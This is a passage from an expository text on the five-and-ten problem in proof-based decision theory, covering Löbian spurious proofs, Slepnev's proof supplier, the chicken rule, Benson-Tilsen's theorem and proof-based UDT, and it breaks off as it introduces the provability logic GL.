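5. □P → A()=5. This is in the text of A(): if P has a proof, the search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
6. □P → P, from 5 and 4.
7. P, from 6 by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof, the search finds it, and the agent returns 5. (For a search with a limit, "□P" has to mean that P has a proof short enough to find.)

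Only line 5 uses the agent's knowledge of its own search. Line 1 needs only the code of the universe, and lines 2 to 4 would hold for any program. Line 5 states what the agent's code does when it finds a certain text, not which action is better.

Every sentence in the derivation is true. The first half of P is true because the agent and the universe both return 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't return 10. Line 5 is true because both of its sides are. PA also proves the natural conditional A()=10 → U()=10, which is consistent with A()=10 → U()=0. Together they imply A()≠10, which is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because taking the ten provably brings nothing, and this is provable because the agent takes the five.

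The agent takes the five even though its search finds the right comparison, "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=10)", which has a very short proof. In this comparison x is less than y, and in that case the code just continues the search. A larger N doesn't help, because the agent still finds the proof that leads it to take the five. Since it never takes the ten, it never observes that the ten was worth taking.

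The post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives an even simpler version of the problem. An agent can drink coffee, with utility 1, or kill itself, with utility −100. It kills itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, it kills itself. Nobody would write this rule on purpose, since a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. The post argues that the five-and-ten agent implicitly follows the same rule.

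PA can prove from the code that P is equivalent to A()=5. Line 4 gives A()=5 → P. Conversely, suppose P is true and the agent returns 10. Then U() returns 0 by P and 10 by its own code, which is impossible. So if P is true, the agent returns 5. The other pairs with x > y don't matter, because they all require U() to return 10 when the agent returns 5, and no such sentence can be true in this universe. In effect, the agent returns 5 if it can prove that it returns 5, just like the program that returns 1 if it can prove that it returns 1.

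For Slepnev's agent, the same sentence P is false. That agent returns 10 and receives 10, so A()=10 → U()=0 has a true antecedent and a false consequent, and PA doesn't prove it. Both agents face the same universe and use the same theory, but what can be proved about the result of taking the ten depends on which agent is choosing.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) concludes more broadly that if an agent obeys any proof that it will take a given action, Löb's theorem yields such a proof for an arbitrary action, whether an adversary presents it or the agent thinks of it unaided. But a sound theory can't prove both A()=5 and A()=10, so the argument can't work for two actions at once. Something about the agent, or about whoever brings it the proofs, must give one action priority. Demski and Garrabrant's code does this by making the ten the default. Slepnev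 had already described a case where the priority comes from outside the agent.

### A supplier of valid proofs

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Nesov and another LessWrong contributor had asked for a formal example. Slepnev's agent doesn't search for proofs but receives one as an input, and it acts on the proof only after checking it. With the two actions renamed 5 and 10, the setup is this:

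```
def U():
    if A(Q()) == 5: return 5
    return 10

def A(p):
    if, for some a and u, p validly proves that
       output a yields utility u and
       any other output yields at most u:
        return a
    otherwise decide in some other way
```

Both claims in the proof are conditionals about the value of A(Q()). The agent's standard is high because the proof must also rule out any better alternative.

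The program Q() supplies the proof. Slepnev first tried giving the agent a fixed text instead. That can't work, because the proof has to be about the agent's reaction to the proof itself, so it would have to contain its own full text along with the rest of the argument. A program that generates the proof can be much shorter than the proof, so the proof has room for a statement about A(Q()).

Let X be the sentence "A(Q())=5 → U()=5, and A(Q())≠5 → U()≤5". Q goes through all possible proofs in order and returns the first proof of X it finds. X refers to Q and Q contains X, so writing them down requires quining.

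Suppose that X has a proof. Q finds one and gives it to the agent, which verifies it and returns 5. U() then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument relies only on the text of the three programs and can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □X → X. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q therefore halts, and the agent takes the five because it has received a valid proof that this is the best it can do.

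The agent never gets to use its other ways of deciding, so it makes no difference how good they are. There is also a valid proof that the ten is best, but Q doesn't supply it. That proof follows from the text of U(), which never returns more than 10.

This matters for the "mathematical intuition subroutine" in Dai's version of UDT. Requiring proofs was meant to stop such a module from misleading the agent with conditionals that are merely true, but Q meets that requirement and still costs the agent five dollars. Slepnev concludes that a UDT agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

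The more troubling case involves no malice. Suppose the universe runs a long and complicated computation before it returns the 10:

```
def U():
    if A() == 5: return 5
    run a long computation
    return 10
```

A natural proof that the ten is best now has to work through that computation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for the five stays about the same length because it uses only the first branch of U() and the fact that the agent takes that branch, so it can ignore the other one.

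Slepnev imagines an intuition module that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs, which seems a sensible way to save time. Here it would begin with the five. If the agent looks for a proof that the five is best, and considers the ten only if it finds none, it is in the same position as Q. A proof in favour of the five makes the agent take the five, whatever could have been proved about the ten, so Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar observation about universes that are provably equivalent to the simple one but harder to predict, where the natural proofs get longer but the spurious ones hardly do.

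Slepnev also considers a universe where the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Taking the five is correct there, and the agent may well take it, but because of the spurious proof. Anyone who tested the agent on this universe would see it choose well, but couldn't infer from that how it would choose when the long branch returns 10.

### Whether the derivation is legitimate

Many readers object to the step □P → P. PA can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent seems to rely on a principle it doesn't have.

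The derivation needs □P → P for only one sentence P, and PA can prove this implication from the agent's source code. If the agent finds a proof of P, it returns 5, and if it returns 5, P is true. PA can prove both steps without assuming that its proofs are reliable. A typical claim about prime numbers would require that assumption, because the agent doesn't make the claim true by finding a proof of it.

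Löb's theorem has a version for searches with a limit on proof length, but one might still worry that the argument needs an endless regress of proofs about proofs, which no such search could contain. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) discuss the same worry in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for DupocBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. DupocBot reads its opponent's source code and defects unless it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent will cooperate. It seems able to cooperate with a copy of itself only if it has already proved that it cooperates.

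Critch and colleagues had shown that two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, so limited searches are no obstacle in principle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the same idea under the name FairBot and credits Critch with the version that halts. Duclaux and colleagues have put their framework for such programs into Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof lengths, they state that dependence in the theorem. DupocBot also shows that a Löbian loop needn't do damage. Two copies cooperate through the same kind of reasoning that leaves the five-and-ten agent with five dollars. The outcomes differ because finding the proof triggers a useful action in DupocBot and a bad one in the five-and-ten agent.

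The most careful objection concerns line 5, □P → A()=5. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* considers an agent that stops as soon as it has proved one action better than the other, and takes that action. Even if P has a proof, the agent may first find a proof of "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=10)", in which case it returns 10. To establish line 5, PA would have to prove that no proof in favour of the ten comes earlier in the search. This doesn't follow from P being provable, and PA can't prove in general that provable sentences have no shorter disproofs.

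The objection is right for this agent, and one can confirm this with Löb's theorem. If the agent checks the shortest proofs first, then in the simple five-and-ten universe it finds the natural comparison first, because that proof is very short, and takes the ten. P is then false. If line 5 had a proof of usable length, the rest of the derivation would follow and PA would prove P, a false sentence. So line 5 has no such proof.

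Contributors discussing Slepnev's 2010 post had run into the same obstacle while trying to get proof-searching agents to cooperate. If one player can stop early, the other has to prove that it will reach one particular proof before any other. Someone suggested that the agent could check all the shorter proofs. The reply was that this requires knowing the proof, or at least its length, whereas the Löbian argument shows only that some proof exists.

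Demski and Garrabrant's agent escapes the objection because it returns 10 only if the whole search fails, which means no proof can make it return 10. A proof of P therefore leads it to take the five, whatever other proofs exist and in whatever order they are found, and line 5 follows directly from the code. The objector foresees this answer and finds it uninteresting. On that reading, the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary sentence and can never do better than five dollars, so its behaviour is not very surprising.

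This objection has some merit. P is the only sentence of the right form that could be true, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by treating the two actions differently. But the code doesn't mention P, and someone who wrote "take the ten unless the five is provably better" could easily believe the rule was a safeguard. The intuition module that examines one action at a time was even less contrived, because its designer only wanted to save time.

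The cases compare as follows, for a theory that is sound and limits that are large enough.

| Agent | What decides the action | Does a proof for the five settle the matter? | Action in the simple universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev's 2010 agent | The highest utility in any proof up to N | No, a higher utility may turn up | 10 |
| Demski and Garrabrant's agent | Any proof that 5 is better; otherwise 10 | Yes | 5 |
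| Agent with the supplier Q | The proof that Q hands over | Yes | 5 |
| Agent that acts on the first comparison, shortest proofs first | Whichever comparison comes first | Only if nothing contrary comes earlier | 10 |

The simple derivation doesn't apply to the agent in the last row, whose choice depends on the order in which it finds the proofs. This doesn't show that such an agent is safe.

### "I maximise money, so five must be more"

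Many people first meet the problem in a form without proofs. The LessWrong wiki page *5-and-10* gives roughly this argument: suppose I take the five. I know that I maximise money, so the five must be more money than the ten. Therefore I should take the five.

This informal argument differs from the Löbian derivation and is worse, because it contains the false claim that five dollars are more than ten. A reasoner who was certain that it maximised money, and knew which amount was larger, should conclude that it won't take the five. The Löbian derivation contains no false arithmetic. It also doesn't need the premise "I maximise money", which is a claim about how good the agent's decisions are in general. Line 5 only describes what one program does when it finds one sentence. In the discussion of the objection to line 5, a reader complained that being a money-optimiser isn't a mathematical fact,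 since an agent could find out from its own behaviour that it isn't one. That is a fair criticism of the informal argument, but it doesn't apply to the formal one.

The wiki page also describes what it calls the heavy ghost problem. The agent reasons that ten is more than five, so it will never take the five. "I take the five" is therefore false and implies any utility, including an enormous one, so the agent takes the five even though it has refuted that action. In the Löbian version, the agent instead avoids the refuted action because it seems to be worth nothing.

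A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post unintentionally showed what is wrong with the opening step. The reader wanted to write the whole decision as a set of axioms, including an axiom that the agent maximises utility: if A()=a → U()=u and A()=b → U()=v, with u > v, then A()≠b. A reply showed that this axiom makes the set contradictory. In the five-and-ten problem, the steps would be as follows.

1. A()=10 → U()=10 and A()=5 → U()=5, from the text of U().
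2. A()≠5, from 1 by the new axiom.
3. A()=5 → U()=1,000,000,000, from 2 by explosion.
4. A()≠10, from 3 and the first half of 1, again by the new axiom.

The agent returns either 5 or 10, so this is a contradiction. The axiom is too strong because it covers every true conditional, including those that are true only because the agent doesn't take the action. Slepnev's agent responds only to the conditionals that it proves within its limit. According to the reply, the rule that turns arguments into actions should stay out of the theory that the agent uses to find the arguments. We can use the rule from outside to check that the agent does well. The agent can't start the heavy ghost argument, because a short proof that it won't take the five would make it take the five.

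All that remains of the informal version is a question about the agent's reasoning. In a reply to the objection about line 5, one commenter argues that the five-and-ten problem isn't tied to any particular algorithm. An agent that ends up with the ten has at some point considered the case in which it takes the five, and one can ask what its reasoning is supposed to have been in that case. For Demski and Garrabrant's agent, the exact answer is that it has found a proof of P. For most other agents, the commenter says, one can't run this test without first changing the algorithm, and whoever makes the change is then partly responsible for the breakdown that follows.

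## Acting against proofs of one's own action, and the order of the search

If PA proves the spurious conditional A()=10 → U()=0, it also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, because it proves the natural conditional A()=10 → U()=10 as well. Nesov's remedy for the five-and-ten problem is to have the agent take an action at once if the theory proves that the agent won't take it. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so a sound theory contains none, and therefore proves no spurious conditional that would lead to one.

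Nesov stated this rule on a decision theory mailing list around April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." That December, Slepnev posted a thought experiment involving an oracle to the list, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev's write-up, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. People now call it the chicken rule.

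### The agent with an oracle

The agent has a list of possible actions and uses its halting oracle only to find out what PA proves.

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() != a": return a
    for each action a:
        find some u such that PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u"
        if there is none: break down and cry
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule. The second loop finds one action conditional for each action, and the last line compares these conditionals. In Newcomb's problem, this agent takes only box 2 and gets the million. The proof of this consists of two lemmas.

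By Lemma 1, PA proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. These are the natural conditionals, and proving them requires assuming very little about the oracle. According to Slepnev, it seems to be enough that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

Lemma 2 is that PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose PA proved A()=1 → U()=42. With Lemma 1, it would also prove A()≠1, since U() returns only one number. The first loop would then find a refuted action and return it. That action would be 1, or possibly 2 if the agent checks 2 first and PA refutes 2 as well. Either way, the agent would do what PA has proved it doesn't do, so PA would have proved a false sentence, which is impossible if PA is sound.

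The first loop therefore finds nothing, the second finds the utilities 1,000,000 and 1,000, and the agent returns 1. The same proof works for the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, and for the five-and-ten problem. Because each action has only one provable utility, it doesn't matter which proof the search reaches first, and the agent needs no limit N.

The chicken rule also fixes the agent that takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. The derivation that made it take the five relied on a proof of P leading to the five. When the agent applies the rule first, a proof of P yields a proof of A()≠10, which makes the agent take the ten. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan 2012) gives the proofs for a similarly lopsided agent, which cooperates if it can prove that cooperating is better and otherwise defects. Nisan soon showed that two copies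 cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and later proved the conjecture that both "defect" when the payoffs of the two actions are swapped. The second result is harder because it requires showing that the agent finds no proof in favour of the wrong action, whereas the first requires only one proof in favour of the right action.

A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested dropping the chicken rule, so that the agent ignores any action PA has refuted, instead of taking it, and chooses the best of the remaining actions. Nesov answered that this amounts to fatalism. If PA proves that the agent takes the five, the ten drops out of the comparison, and the agent takes the five for a reason unrelated to money. It would be predicting what it will do from the laws of nature, when it should be deciding what to do. A proof of A()≠10 would also help make its own conclusion true, which is the kind of situation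 in which Löb's theorem produces unwanted proofs.

Another reader suggested identifying spurious conditionals directly: P → Q might be spurious if there is a proof of ¬P, or of Q, that is shorter than any other proof of P → Q. Slepnev replied that others on the mailing list had already proposed this, and that one can defeat it by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee would then depend on the details of how the system lists its proofs. The chicken rule avoids this problem because it doesn't need to distinguish spurious conditionals from natural ones.

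### Why consistency is not enough

Lemma 2 assumes that PA is sound, because consistency would be too weak. To show this, we can give the agent the consistent but unsound theory from earlier, PA with the added axiom □⊥ ("PA proves a contradiction"), which we call S. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the ten first.

1. S proves that S itself is inconsistent, because every proof in PA is also a proof in S. So S proves that every sentence has a proof in S, including A()≠10.
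2. By its code, the agent takes the ten if A()≠10 has a proof. So S proves A()=10.
3. Therefore S proves A()≠5.
4. S is consistent, so it doesn't also prove A()≠10. The agent's check for the ten finds nothing.
5. The check for the five finds the proof from step 3, and the agent takes the five.

With this theory, the agent takes whichever of the two actions it checks second, regardless of what either action pays.

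Commenters on Slepnev's post worked out what each check requires. For the action checked first, consistency is enough. If S proves A()≠10, it also proves that it proves this, and from the agent's code it then derives A()=10, which is a contradiction. For the action checked second, S can't complete the same argument, because it would also have to prove that the first check failed. That means proving that some sentence has no proof in S, which S can't do if it is consistent. The contradiction appears only when one adds the axiom "S is consistent" to S, so the agent is safe with two actions if S remains consistent after this addition. Nisan assumes this about PA to show that the agent never acts on the chicken rule. The assumption follows from the soundness of PA, but it fails for the theory S above.

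PA can't prove Lemma 2, so this agent, like Slepnev's earlier one, can't use our argument to prove its own action and trigger the rule. Slepnev suggests that the argument can probably be carried out in a stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard set theory. An agent that used ZFC instead of PA would also choose correctly, but proving this requires assuming that ZFC is sound.

### Optimal relative to a theory

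Slepnev describes the agent as optimal relative to its formal system, meaning that it returns whatever action the system proves to be best, if there is one. The agent with the limit N lacks this guarantee. It receives the utility it expects, but may have proved only worthless conditionals about the actions it rejects. The new agent has exactly one provable utility for each action, so the utility of a rejected action at least has a definite value, though in some universes that value is wrong.

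If PA does not prove a utility for every action, the agent breaks down. Slepnev hoped that the universes where this doesn't happen would roughly match the informal class of fair, or extensional, problems, but had no strong argument that they do. Unfair problems make a poor test because someone can devise one to punish any decision theory.

A small difference between two players is enough to cause a breakdown. Suppose two agents of this kind play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3, differing only in that A checks defection first in its chicken rule while B checks cooperation first. In PA with the axiom □⊥, each provably takes the action it checks first, so A defects and gets 3 while B cooperates and gets 0. This theory is consistent, so plain PA can't prove any other utility for A's defection or for B's cooperation. If A found a utility for both of its actions, the one for defection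 would be 3, the highest payoff, so A would defect and actually receive 3. That would require B to cooperate. But the only utility B can find for cooperating is 0, and defecting always brings at least 1, so B never cooperates. A's search therefore fails to find both utilities, and A breaks down.

A reader proposed counting such an action as worth 0 and carrying on. Slepnev agreed that this variant would work, but didn't want to call it optimal in universes where some actions have no provable utility. Such universes often come from games between different players, for which nobody had a good solution. The choice of 0 is also arbitrary. An action that brings a million dollars, but not provably, would lose to one that provably brings a dollar.

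### A guard of limited length

An ordinary program can't rule out proofs of every length, but it may not have to. Nesov's (2012) *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* compares the chicken rule to the standard argument that no program can predict, for every program, whether it halts. Given such a predictor, one could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. An agent can likewise do the opposite of what it proves about its own action, and it only needs to remain unpredictable to itself until it has decided.

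For Newcomb's problem, both action conditionals have natural proofs that can be written out. Let L be the length of the longer proof. The agent checks proofs in order of length, so it finds both conditionals by the time it has checked all proofs up to length L. Before this search, it runs a guard that checks all proofs up to some length greater than L. If any of them proves that the agent won't take a particular action, the agent takes that action.

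The guard has to extend to a little over 2L. Suppose the agent could find a spurious conditional such as A()=1 → U()=0 with a proof no longer than L. A proof of A()≠1 could then have three parts:

1. the natural proof of A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, of length at most L;
2. the spurious proof of A()=1 → U()=0, of length at most L;
3. a few lines that derive A()≠1 from the two.

This proof is only slightly longer than 2L, so the guard would have found it and the agent would have returned 1, making A()≠1 false. So if the theory is sound, no spurious conditional has a proof short enough for the agent to find before it decides. PA still proves which action the agent takes, but every such proof is too long for the guard to find.

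None of this needs an oracle, but it does need a great deal of computation. With a fixed alphabet, doubling the length of the texts roughly squares their number, so the guard takes far longer than the search it protects.

The other drawback is that someone has to tell the agent what L is. The agent can't infer L from the first conditional it proves for each action, because those conditionals may be spurious. Suppose it finds a spurious one with a short proof of length n and sets its guard to a little over 2n. If the natural proof has a much greater length L, the refutation that combines the two proofs is about n+L long, which is beyond the guard's limit. This could happen in the universe from *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that runs a long computation before it returns the 10.

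In the comments on Nesov's post, a reader called endoself pointed out that the length of the guard is part of the agent's code, so changing it may change the length of proofs about the agent, including the natural ones. Nesov conceded that this could happen. L must still be an upper bound once the agent has a guard calculated from it. This is not a problem in the simple Newcomb program, because the natural proofs don't use the agent's code. If the predictor is a translation of the agent into another language, the proof that the two agree has to mention the number in the guard, but a larger number adds only a few digits. If the proof has to follow the guard's search step by step, however, every increase in L lengthens the proof by much more than the increase, so no L is an upper bound.

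### Doing without the rule

The agent can also do without either the rule or L if it keeps searching after it finds the first conditional. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) starts from a different problem. The oracle agent has to compare utilities, but no program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, even with an oracle. The post's agent therefore looks for proofs of lower bounds, A()=a → U()≥u, where u is a fraction, and after a set time takes the action with the highest bound. As with Slepnev's agent with the limit N, if the theory is sound, the agent receives at least the highest bound it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore takes only box 2 if it has enough time.

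Nesov suggested that, instead of using a time limit, the agent find upper and lower bounds on each action's utility and act as soon as the ranges no longer overlap. The post's author answered with a case where this fails. If the theory quickly proves A()≠1, the agent can assign action 1 the range from 0 to 0. It then correctly assigns action 2 the range from 1,000 to 1,000 and takes both boxes, because the ranges don't overlap. This can happen even if the theory is sound, because the agent never takes action 1. Nesov replied that the chicken rule would prevent it. So an agent that stops early needs the rule, while an agent that keeps looking for something better until its time is up can do without it. The designer of the second agent must choose the time limit, and if it is too short, the agent won't prove the conditionals it needs.

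### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

Benson-Tilsen studied an agent that stops early and knows its search order. The agent has a halting oracle and no chicken rule. For each action, it checks the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first utility for which PA proves the conditional.

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each possible utility u, in the order fixed for a:
            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
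                store u for a, and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored utility
```

The universe is extensional and transparent, so each action aᵢ has a true utility uᵢ and PA proves A()=aᵢ → U()=uᵢ. Let fᵢ be the first utility the agent tries for aᵢ. The agent always stores either fᵢ or uᵢ. If PA proves that aᵢ yields any utility other than uᵢ, it also proves A()≠aᵢ. By explosion, it then proves every utility for aᵢ, so the agent stores fᵢ, the first one it tries. Otherwise it stores uᵢ. PA can also prove that the agent stores one of these two values.

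If two actions have the same stored utility, the agent takes the one that comes later in its list. To cover ties, let us say that one action's value beats another's if it is higher, or if the two are equal and its action comes later. Benson-Tilsen's other terms are these:

- aₖ is above aᵢ if uₖ beats uᵢ. It is below aᵢ if uᵢ beats uₖ.
- aₖ dominates aᵢ if both uₖ and fₖ beat fᵢ.
- aₖ is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

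By the theorem, exactly one action is safe, and the agent takes it. Anyone who knows the values of f and u can therefore find the agent's choice with a few comparisons.

Suppose there are two actions, a₁ and a₂, and a₂ is better (u₂ > u₁). By the theorem, the agent takes the worse action, a₁, if a₁ dominates a₂, and otherwise takes a₂.

Suppose that a₁ dominates a₂. PA can reason as follows.

1. □(A()≠a₂) → the agent stores f₂ for a₂, because every conditional about a₂ is then provable.
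2. The agent stores f₁ or u₁ for a₁.
3. □(A()≠a₂) → A()=a₁, from 1 and 2, because f₁ and u₁ both beat f₂.
4. □(A()≠a₂) → A()≠a₂, from 3.
5. A()≠a₂, from 4 by Löb's theorem.

If PA is sound, the agent therefore takes a₁, the worse action.

Now suppose that a₁ does not dominate a₂, but that the agent takes a₁ anyway. The conditional it stored for a₁ has a true antecedent, so the stored utility is u₁. For a₂ it must have stored something that u₁ beats. That can't be u₂, so it is f₂. Since u₁ beats f₂ and a₁ still doesn't dominate a₂, f₁ must fail to beat f₂, which means that f₂ beats f₁. PA can also prove that the agent stores f₂ for a₂. This was the first value the agent tried, and the oracle said "yes", so PA doesn't have to prove that any earlier attempt failed. PA can then continue:

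1. The agent stores f₂ for a₂.
2. □(A()≠a₁) → the agent stores f₁ for a₁.
3. □(A()≠a₁) → A()=a₂, because f₂ beats f₁.
4. A()≠a₁, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

But we supposed that the agent takes a₁, so PA has proved a false sentence. The supposition was wrong, and the agent takes a₂.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the five be a₁ and the ten a₂, so that u₁=5 and u₂=10. If the agent tries 0 first for both actions, f₁=0 doesn't beat f₂=0 because ties go to the ten, so the five doesn't dominate and the agent takes the ten. If it tries 1 first for the five and 0 first for the ten, both 5 and 1 beat 0, so the five dominates and the agent takes it. Changing one first guess from 0 to 1 costs the agent five dollars, even though neither action ever pays 0 or 1.

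The order of the actions also matters. If the agent tries 0 first for both actions but lists the ten before the five, the five wins ties. It now dominates the ten, so the agent takes it.

| First value tried for the five | First value tried for the ten | Action that wins ties | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | either | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | either | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7 | either | 10 |
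| 10 | 10 | either | 10 |

In the fourth row, the agent tries the correct value for the five first, which only helps the five to dominate. In the fifth row, the agent first tries an absurdly high value for the five. It still takes the ten, because a refuted ten would be stored as 7, and the five's true value is no higher than that. The agent chooses wrongly only when a refutation would make the better action look worse than the alternative.

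### Only the highest value first is safe

A designer who knows the possible utilities, but not which action leads to which, can't use the table to choose the first values. Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that the search is certain to lead to the best action only if the first value tried for every action is at least as high as every possible utility. If there is no highest utility, the designer can use the symbol ∞, treated as larger than any number.

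This is enough because no true utility then beats a first value, apart from harmless ties at the top. No action dominates a better one, and the agent takes the action with the highest true utility.

To see that nothing less will do, take the action with the lowest first value and suppose that some possible utility is higher than that value. Another action might have this utility. Its own first value is at least as high as the lowest, so it dominates the action we started with. The agent will then never take that action, however much it would bring. (Ties can be broken by choosing, among the actions with the lowest first value, the one that comes first in the list.)

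Starting with ∞ is another form of the chicken rule. U() never returns ∞, so PA can prove A()=a → U()=∞ only if it proves A()≠a. The agent would then store ∞ for a and take an action that PA proves it doesn't take, which is impossible if PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen sums up the result as "playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win."

The slogan is broader than the corollary, which covers agents that have an oracle, store the first provable utility for each action and then take the highest, in universes that are extensional and transparent. The corollary doesn't cover Slepnev's agent with the limit N or the agent that collects lower bounds, which both keep looking for better conditionals. It also concerns what a designer can guarantee in advance. In a particular universe, other first values may work, as the first row of the table shows. The agent must also know its own search order.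 Benson-Tilsen notes that the derivation for the five may fail otherwise.

### Searching from the best outcome down

The algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein call proof-based UDT takes a finite list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and acts on the first conditional it can prove. It has no rule about refuted actions.

```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a:
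            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u": return a
    return the first action in the list
```

Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action a. By explosion, PA also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent will therefore return either a or an earlier action while it is still trying that outcome. It cannot return a, because PA would then have proved a false sentence. If it returns an earlier action b, PA has proved that b leads to the best outcome, and the agent gets that outcome because it does take b. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA refutes no action and every conditional it proves is natural. The first pass through the actions therefore serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

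Soares and Fallenstein first concluded from this argument that PA can't refute any of the agent's actions, but their paper *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) allows for the exception. The five-and-ten problem provides an example. If the agent tries the ten before the five, it first checks whether PA proves A()=10 → U()=10. PA does prove this and can verify that it does, so it also proves A()=10 and A()≠5. It then proves that taking the five would yield any amount, but the agent has already taken the ten. If the agent tries the five first, it first checks whether PA proves A()=5 → U()=10. PA doesn't prove this, but it can't prove that it doesn't, so it can't prove which action the agent takes.

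Both papers trace the result to the consistency of PA. As with the chicken rule, consistency is enough only for the first action in the list. An agent of this kind that used PA with the axiom □⊥ would prove that its first question gets a "yes", and so that it takes the first action. It would therefore prove that it does not take the second action, vacuously prove that the second action leads to the best outcome, and take it, unless the first action actually leads to that outcome.

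Slepnev's agent breaks down if even one action has no provable utility. This agent instead chooses the action with the best outcome it can prove, or the first action in its list if it can prove no outcomes. It will still pass over an action whose benefits are real but unprovable, which Soares and Fallenstein expect to be a problem when the environment involves chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

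### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the chicken rule because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack that excludes one kind of contradiction without providing a way to work out what an untaken action would have led to.

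The charge of sabotage is true, but the agent can still get the facts it needs for its decision. PA can't prove A()=1 or A()=2 for the Newcomb agent, but it proves what follows from each. Nesov gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent should be unable to prove that it cooperates but able to prove that if it cooperates, so does the other player. In the comments, Nesov suggests that control over an event may consist in being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own decision. On this view, an agent that could already prove what it was going to do would lack something it needs in order to choose.

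Benson-Tilsen's corollary is also a partial defence of the rule, since it shows that agents of one type can't be sure of the best action without something equivalent. Benson-Tilsen takes it as "some small evidence" that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge. Searching from the best outcome down also weakens the complaint a little, because an agent that searches this way can sometimes prove what it will do and still choose correctly.

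*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* also argues that the rule leaves a gap. Suppose the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and only that number. From brain scans, one can prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. One can also prove that if it takes the ten, it will picture a 10. Assuming that it takes the ten then leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove that taking the ten yields any utility one likes, even though nobody has proved that the agent won't take it.

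This objection doesn't work against the agent with an oracle. PA derives A()≠10 in a line or two from "it pictures only a 5" and "if it takes the ten, it pictures a 10". The oracle reports every sentence that PA proves, however indirect the proof, so the chicken rule applies and the agent takes the ten. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited guard, because the combined proof might be just too long for the guard to find.

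The example does show that an agent with the chicken rule can't use reliable information that settles what it will do. If someone adds the result of the brain scan to its theory, the agent takes the ten, and the result turns out to be wrong. Likewise, if a designer added the axiom "the agent never takes action a" as a safety assumption, the agent would immediately take a. The rule is harmless only if everything in the theory is true, including what the theory implies about the agent.

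Whether the agent would delete the rule is harder to say. Without the rule, the search order may lead the agent to take the five, because the rule's presence changes what PA can prove even though, with a sound theory, the rule never takes effect. A small example suggests that an agent might still choose to go without it. Suppose an agent that searches from the best outcome down must choose a successor to face the five-and-ten problem. Both candidates try 1 first for the five and 0 first for the ten, but only one of them has the chicken rule. PA proves that the candidate without the rule takes the five, so choosing it provably brings 5. The candidate with the rule would take the ten, but PA can't prove this, because a proof that it doesn't take the five would make it take the five. The agent finds no proof of an outcome of 10 for either candidate, moves on to 5, and chooses the successor without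 the rule.

An agent that compared lower bounds would at least be indifferent, since both successors provably yield at least 5. To prefer the one with the rule, it would have to trust that PA is sound, which PA can't prove.

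## Agents and universes as formulas of provability logic

So far, each claim about what an agent does has needed its own argument about what PA can and can't prove. For agents with a halting oracle, a short calculation can replace most of these arguments. Slepnev had the idea of writing the agent and the universe as formulas of provability logic. Fallenstein then showed how to derive the formulas from the source code of the two programs. Anyone can then work out the agent's action mechanically from the formulas.

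### The logic GL

Logicians call the standard provability logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the symbols ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the box. They contain no numbers and no "for all". The axioms of GL are the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic and all formulas of these two forms:

- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
- □(□P → P) → □P

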